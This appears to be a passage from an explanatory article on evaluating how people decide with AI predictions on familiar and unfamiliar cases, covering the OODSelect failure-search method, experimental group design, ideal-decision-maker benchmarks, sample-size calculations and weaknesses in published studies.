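Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, and a fifth of the cases are unfamiliar. The model is right on 90% of familiar cases and 60% of unfamiliar ones, while people working alone are right on 70% of both. People who always follow the model are right 84% of the time (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60%). People who follow it on familiar cases and use their own judgment on the rest are right 86% of the time (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70%).

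Switching at the right moments therefore adds only two percentage points, although it removes a quarter of the errors on unfamiliar cases. A different interface could also reach 86% by helping people catch a quarter of the model's errors on familiar cases, without helping on unfamiliar ones. The table compares the three, assuming that an error costs 1,000 euros on a familiar case and 10,000 on an unfamiliar one.

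| What people do | Familiar cases right | Unfamiliar cases right | All cases right | Cost of errors per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the model | 90% | 60% | 84% | €88,000 |
| Use their own judgment on unfamiliar cases | 90% | 70% | 86% | €68,000 |
| Catch a quarter of the model's errors on familiar cases | 92.5% | 60% | 86% | €86,000 |

An office that looked only at overall accuracy would see no difference between the last two rows. It needs separate results for familiar and unfamiliar cases, weighted by how much harm each error causes. Writing in AI Frontiers, the researchers who ran the nursing study similarly recommend testing people and AI together, and looking separately at cases where the AI excels, struggles and fails. They call their method Joint Activity Testing, and report that it revealed significant vulnerabilities in every system they tested, though each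 had looked impressive on its own.

### Finding cases on which the model fails

Researchers often create unfamiliar cases by leaving one kind of case out of the training data, as Liu and colleagues did with young defendants, or by distorting photographs. These methods produce only the kinds of failure the researchers thought of. Records from another site or a later year are more realistic, but the model may handle most of them well.

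*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to search such records for problems. Models that are more accurate in their original setting are usually more accurate in a new one too. The paper's method, OODSelect, looks for groups of cases where this pattern reverses. A reversal suggests that models owe some of their accuracy to a shortcut that fails elsewhere. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) describes how a model might associate a disease with an irrelevant marking on one hospital's X-rays, then miss the disease at a hospital that doesn't use the marking.

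The method has four steps:

1. Train many different models on data from the original setting, and measure their accuracy on held-out cases from that setting.
2. Run them on cases with known answers from the new setting, and record which cases each model gets right.
3. Choose a number of cases, S. Search for the S new cases on which the models' accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with their accuracy in the original setting.
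4. Check the correlation on models that played no part in the search.

There are far too many possible groups to try them all. Instead, the software gives each case a weight between 0 and 1 and gradually adjusts the weights to reduce

correlation + λ × (S − sum of weights)²

The second term keeps the total weight close to S, and λ controls how strictly.

One test measured how accurately the models detected signs of disease in chest X-rays from a new hospital system. Across all 71,433 X-rays, the correlation between the models' accuracy in the old and new settings was 0.86. In a group of 55,000 of these X-rays, it was −0.60. For each of several datasets, the table shows the largest group the method found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

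| Cases from the new setting | Total | Largest group with a reversed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Tissue slides from one hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| Wildlife photographs | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told Jarvis that the best model on average could be the worst for 6–75% of the new data. The correlations show only that models with higher accuracy in the original setting tend to do worse on these cases. The best model may not be the worst on them, and it may still get most of them right. A designer who uses the method therefore has to check how often the office's own model is wrong on the selected cases.

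When Salaudeen and colleagues selected the cases that models most often got wrong, the correlation was close to zero, so OODSelect does more than pick out hard or mislabelled cases. Selecting the images least similar to the training data often gave a positive correlation, which suggests that distance-based detectors can miss failures caused by shortcuts. If a designer tests a warning flag only on cases that the detector flags, the flag will look better than it is.

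The researchers have published their code and the groups they found, but few offices could run OODSelect themselves, since it involved training up to 4,200 models per dataset. A simpler method is for an office to compare the model's accuracy across sites, years or flat sizes in its recent records, and take test cases from the group where it is least accurate. The office should use half of the records to find that group and the other half to supply the test cases. Otherwise, it may pick a group where the model did badly only by chance.

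### Comparison groups and instructions

To test a warning flag, the office needs at least three randomly assigned groups, all judging cases from the same pool. The first works without the model, the second sees its predictions, and the third sees the predictions with the flag. The office needs the first group to tell whether wrong answers came from bad advice or hard cases. Comparing the second and third groups shows whether the flag made any difference. A fourth group could see the same number of flags on randomly chosen cases, to show whether people benefit from knowing which cases are unfamiliar or just become more cautious.

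Each person should see both familiar and unfamiliar cases. The results of *Warnings and Endorsements* suggest that a test with only one kind would be too easy.

The instructions participants get matter as much as the groups they are in. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) argues that researchers can call a decision flawed only if the participant had enough information to work out the best one, including how answers will be scored and how likely each outcome is. Of the 39 studies it examined that drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions with AI, only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one condition.

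Earlier tests often told people the model's accuracy on held-out data and then showed them cases on which its accuracy was different. A test that adds unfamiliar cases can easily repeat this mistake. Someone who reads "90% accurate" and sees no sign that a case is unusual has good reason to follow the model. If they follow a wrong prediction, their error shows that the screen lacks a warning and isn't evidence that they were careless.

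The test should mainly measure the decisions people make, counted separately for when the advice is right and when it is wrong on each kind of case. Questionnaires can supplement these counts but not replace them, because people can misjudge how a tool affects their work. AI Frontiers describes a 2025 study by the research organisation METR in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster.

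### The best decision with the same information

If a flag doesn't improve people's decisions, either it gave them too little information or they used the information badly. To tell which, Guo and colleagues compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. This decision-maker knows how often the person and the model are right in each kind of situation, and always chooses the answer more likely to be right.

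In the example above, an ideal decision-maker who can't tell which cases are unfamiliar should always follow the model, and will be right 84% of the time. With a flag that marks every unfamiliar case and no others, the figure rises to 86%.

A realistic flag may not help people make better decisions. The detector described earlier flags 80% of unfamiliar cases and 10% of familiar ones, so out of 1,000 cases it flags 160 unfamiliar and 80 familiar ones. The model is right on 168 of these 240 cases (96 unfamiliar and 72 familiar), and people working alone would also be right on 168. Switching to their own judgment on flagged cases therefore doesn't improve their accuracy, unless they have other information about which predictions to doubt. The office can learn before recruiting anyone that it needs a better detector or a better way to judge flagged cases. Hullman and colleagues recommend simulating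 an ideal decision-maker in this way before any study.

Even if the flag is perfect, people may fall short of 86%. Guo and colleagues divide this shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the model too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong cases. They separate the two by calculating the best result anyone could achieve while following the model as often as the participants did.

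If people's errors are unrelated to the model's, the two will disagree on 364 of 1,000 cases, of which 272 are familiar and 92 are unfamiliar. The ideal decision-maker follows the model only on the familiar cases, or 75% of the disagreements. The table shows three other ways to handle these disagreements.

| When they disagree with the model, people | Actual accuracy | Best accuracy at that rate of following | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
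|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow it | 84.0% | 84.0% | 2.0 points | 0 |
| Follow it 75% of the time, at random | 80.5% | 86.0% | 0 | 5.5 points |
| Follow it 50% of the time, at random | 77.0% | 80.7% | 5.3 points | 3.7 points |

People in the second row follow the model exactly as often as they should, so encouraging them to trust it more or less would not solve their problem. They need help telling the cases apart. People in the third row need that help too, and they also need to follow the model more often.

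Guo and colleagues applied this method to an experiment by Bansal and others, in which people answered questions from a law school entrance exam with an AI's help. Bansal's team suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. The new analysis confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but this hurt their performance far less than following it on the wrong questions did.

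In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, even the ideal decision-maker did only slightly better than someone who always followed the AI, so the experiment had almost no chance of showing a benefit from human judgment. The invented example has a similar weakness, with a gap of only two points between always following the AI and ideal switching. If half of the test cases were unfamiliar, the gap would be five points (75% for always following and 80% for ideal switching).

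*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) analysed an experiment in which people failed to use much of the information in an AI's predictions. The predictions contained about 65% of the information value available for the decisions. Decisions people made alone contained 15%, and those they made with the AI's help contained only 30%.

The method requires people's answers without the prediction as well as their final ones. The office can have them judge all the cases alone first, or answer each case before seeing its prediction. The second option can change the behavior the office wants to measure. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a third experiment, on predicting rearrest, in which people who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. If the finished interface won't ask for a first answer, at least one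 test group should work without that step.

### How many people to test

For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two success rates, p and q, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

7.85 × (p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / (p − q)²

independent decisions.

| Difference to detect | Decisions per group |
|---|---|
| 84% and 86%, all cases | 5,000 |
| 60% and 70%, unfamiliar cases | 350 |
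| 60% and 65%, unfamiliar cases | 1,470 |

The difference is much easier to detect on unfamiliar cases than overall, but the second row assumes that everyone responds perfectly to the flag. If people get only half of the possible benefit, as in the third row, the office needs four times as many decisions.

One person's decisions also tend to be similar, so ten decisions by one person provide less information than one decision from each of ten people. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the required number of decisions by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of decisions per person and r is the correlation between them. With ten unfamiliar cases per person and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9. Each group then needs about 67 people to detect the ten-point difference and about 280 to detect the five-point one. Participants should not all judge the same ten cases, because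 the result might depend on something peculiar to those cases.

If a fifth of the cases are unfamiliar, each person has to judge 50 cases to reach ten unfamiliar ones. Making half of the cases unfamiliar reduces this to 20 but makes the test less realistic. People who see unfamiliar cases this often will probably be more alert than they would be at work. They would also have more reason to heed the detector's warnings, which would be right 89% of the time instead of 67%. The office could use the half-and-half mix for the main test and check the result with a smaller group that sees the normal mix. To estimate overall accuracy at work, it should weight the results for familiar and unfamiliar cases by their real shares, 80% and 20%.

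Before the test begins, the office should write down what result would stop the launch. If the interface fails and developers change it, they should test it again on new cases. The researchers in AI Frontiers warn that fixing each problem as it appears can create new ones, and that no test covers every way a system can fail. They recommend focusing on whether people can recognise and recover from unexpected errors.

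### How published experiments measure up

Many published experiments would not meet these standards. Some rely on ratings of trust, and many last less than an hour. Some of the more encouraging results come from very small studies, such as the pilot study of specific warnings, which had six people per group.

Participants also have little at stake. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of decisions with AI that used paid online participants. Only 52 mentioned a bonus, and only 12 discussed how payment might have affected the results. We can't assume that higher stakes would make people more careful. One study in the review found that rewards affected over-reliance, but the small bonus in Yin and colleagues' speed-dating experiment made no detectable difference. At work, people also face fatigue, time pressure and blame, which a short online task leaves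 out.

Jason Collins, who works on using AI to improve financial decisions, criticizes this research more broadly in *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research* (Collins, 2025). He describes reading hundreds of experimental papers and finding weak theory, small samples and almost no studies that were preregistered, with the hypotheses and planned analysis published before data collection. Without preregistration, researchers can try several reasonable analyses and report the one that gives a striking result. Experimental psychology had the same problems, and when a large project repeated published psychology studies, only 36% of the results held up.

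Fewer than 10% of the papers Collins read had openly available data. When he asked researchers for their data and materials, about 20% sent them within a day, typically people in economics, management and business schools. Most never replied. He therefore starts from a "default of disbelief" and changes his mind only slightly in response to a finding until independent, preregistered experiments replicate it.

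These percentages come from one person's reading and emails, not a systematic survey, and Collins acknowledges exceptions. But the reviews by Hullman and colleagues and Kaur and colleagues counted related faults. The law exam experiment also shows the value of sharing data, since other researchers could correct the explanation only because the original team gave them its data.

The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues avoids several of these problems. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky published the plan in 2024, in *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, two years before the paper on the experiment. They also measured decisions and tested their proposed policy on new participants. Yin and colleagues' work on stated accuracy is also stronger than most, because they preregistered their hypotheses and ran follow-up experiments with hundreds of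 people. Both studies still used short online tasks.

Studies of bail judges cover professionals making real decisions with serious consequences, but researchers who study court records can't choose which cases are unfamiliar or what each judge sees. The experiments with loan specialists and recruiters also involved professionals, but the stakes were artificial.

None of these stronger studies was designed to test what people do when a case is unlike the training data. The experiments that did test this, such as Liu and colleagues' work on young defendants, mostly used online participants with no experience of the task.

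Comparing versions of a product on real users can miss improvements on unfamiliar cases. If 2% of cases are unfamiliar, an interface that raises accuracy on them from 60% to 70% improves overall accuracy by only 0.2 points. A company that compares averages would probably miss the improvement, and could discard the better interface because users find it slower. Collins expects companies to discover for themselves which ideas work, since they routinely make such comparisons, and this may be true of features that affect every user every day.
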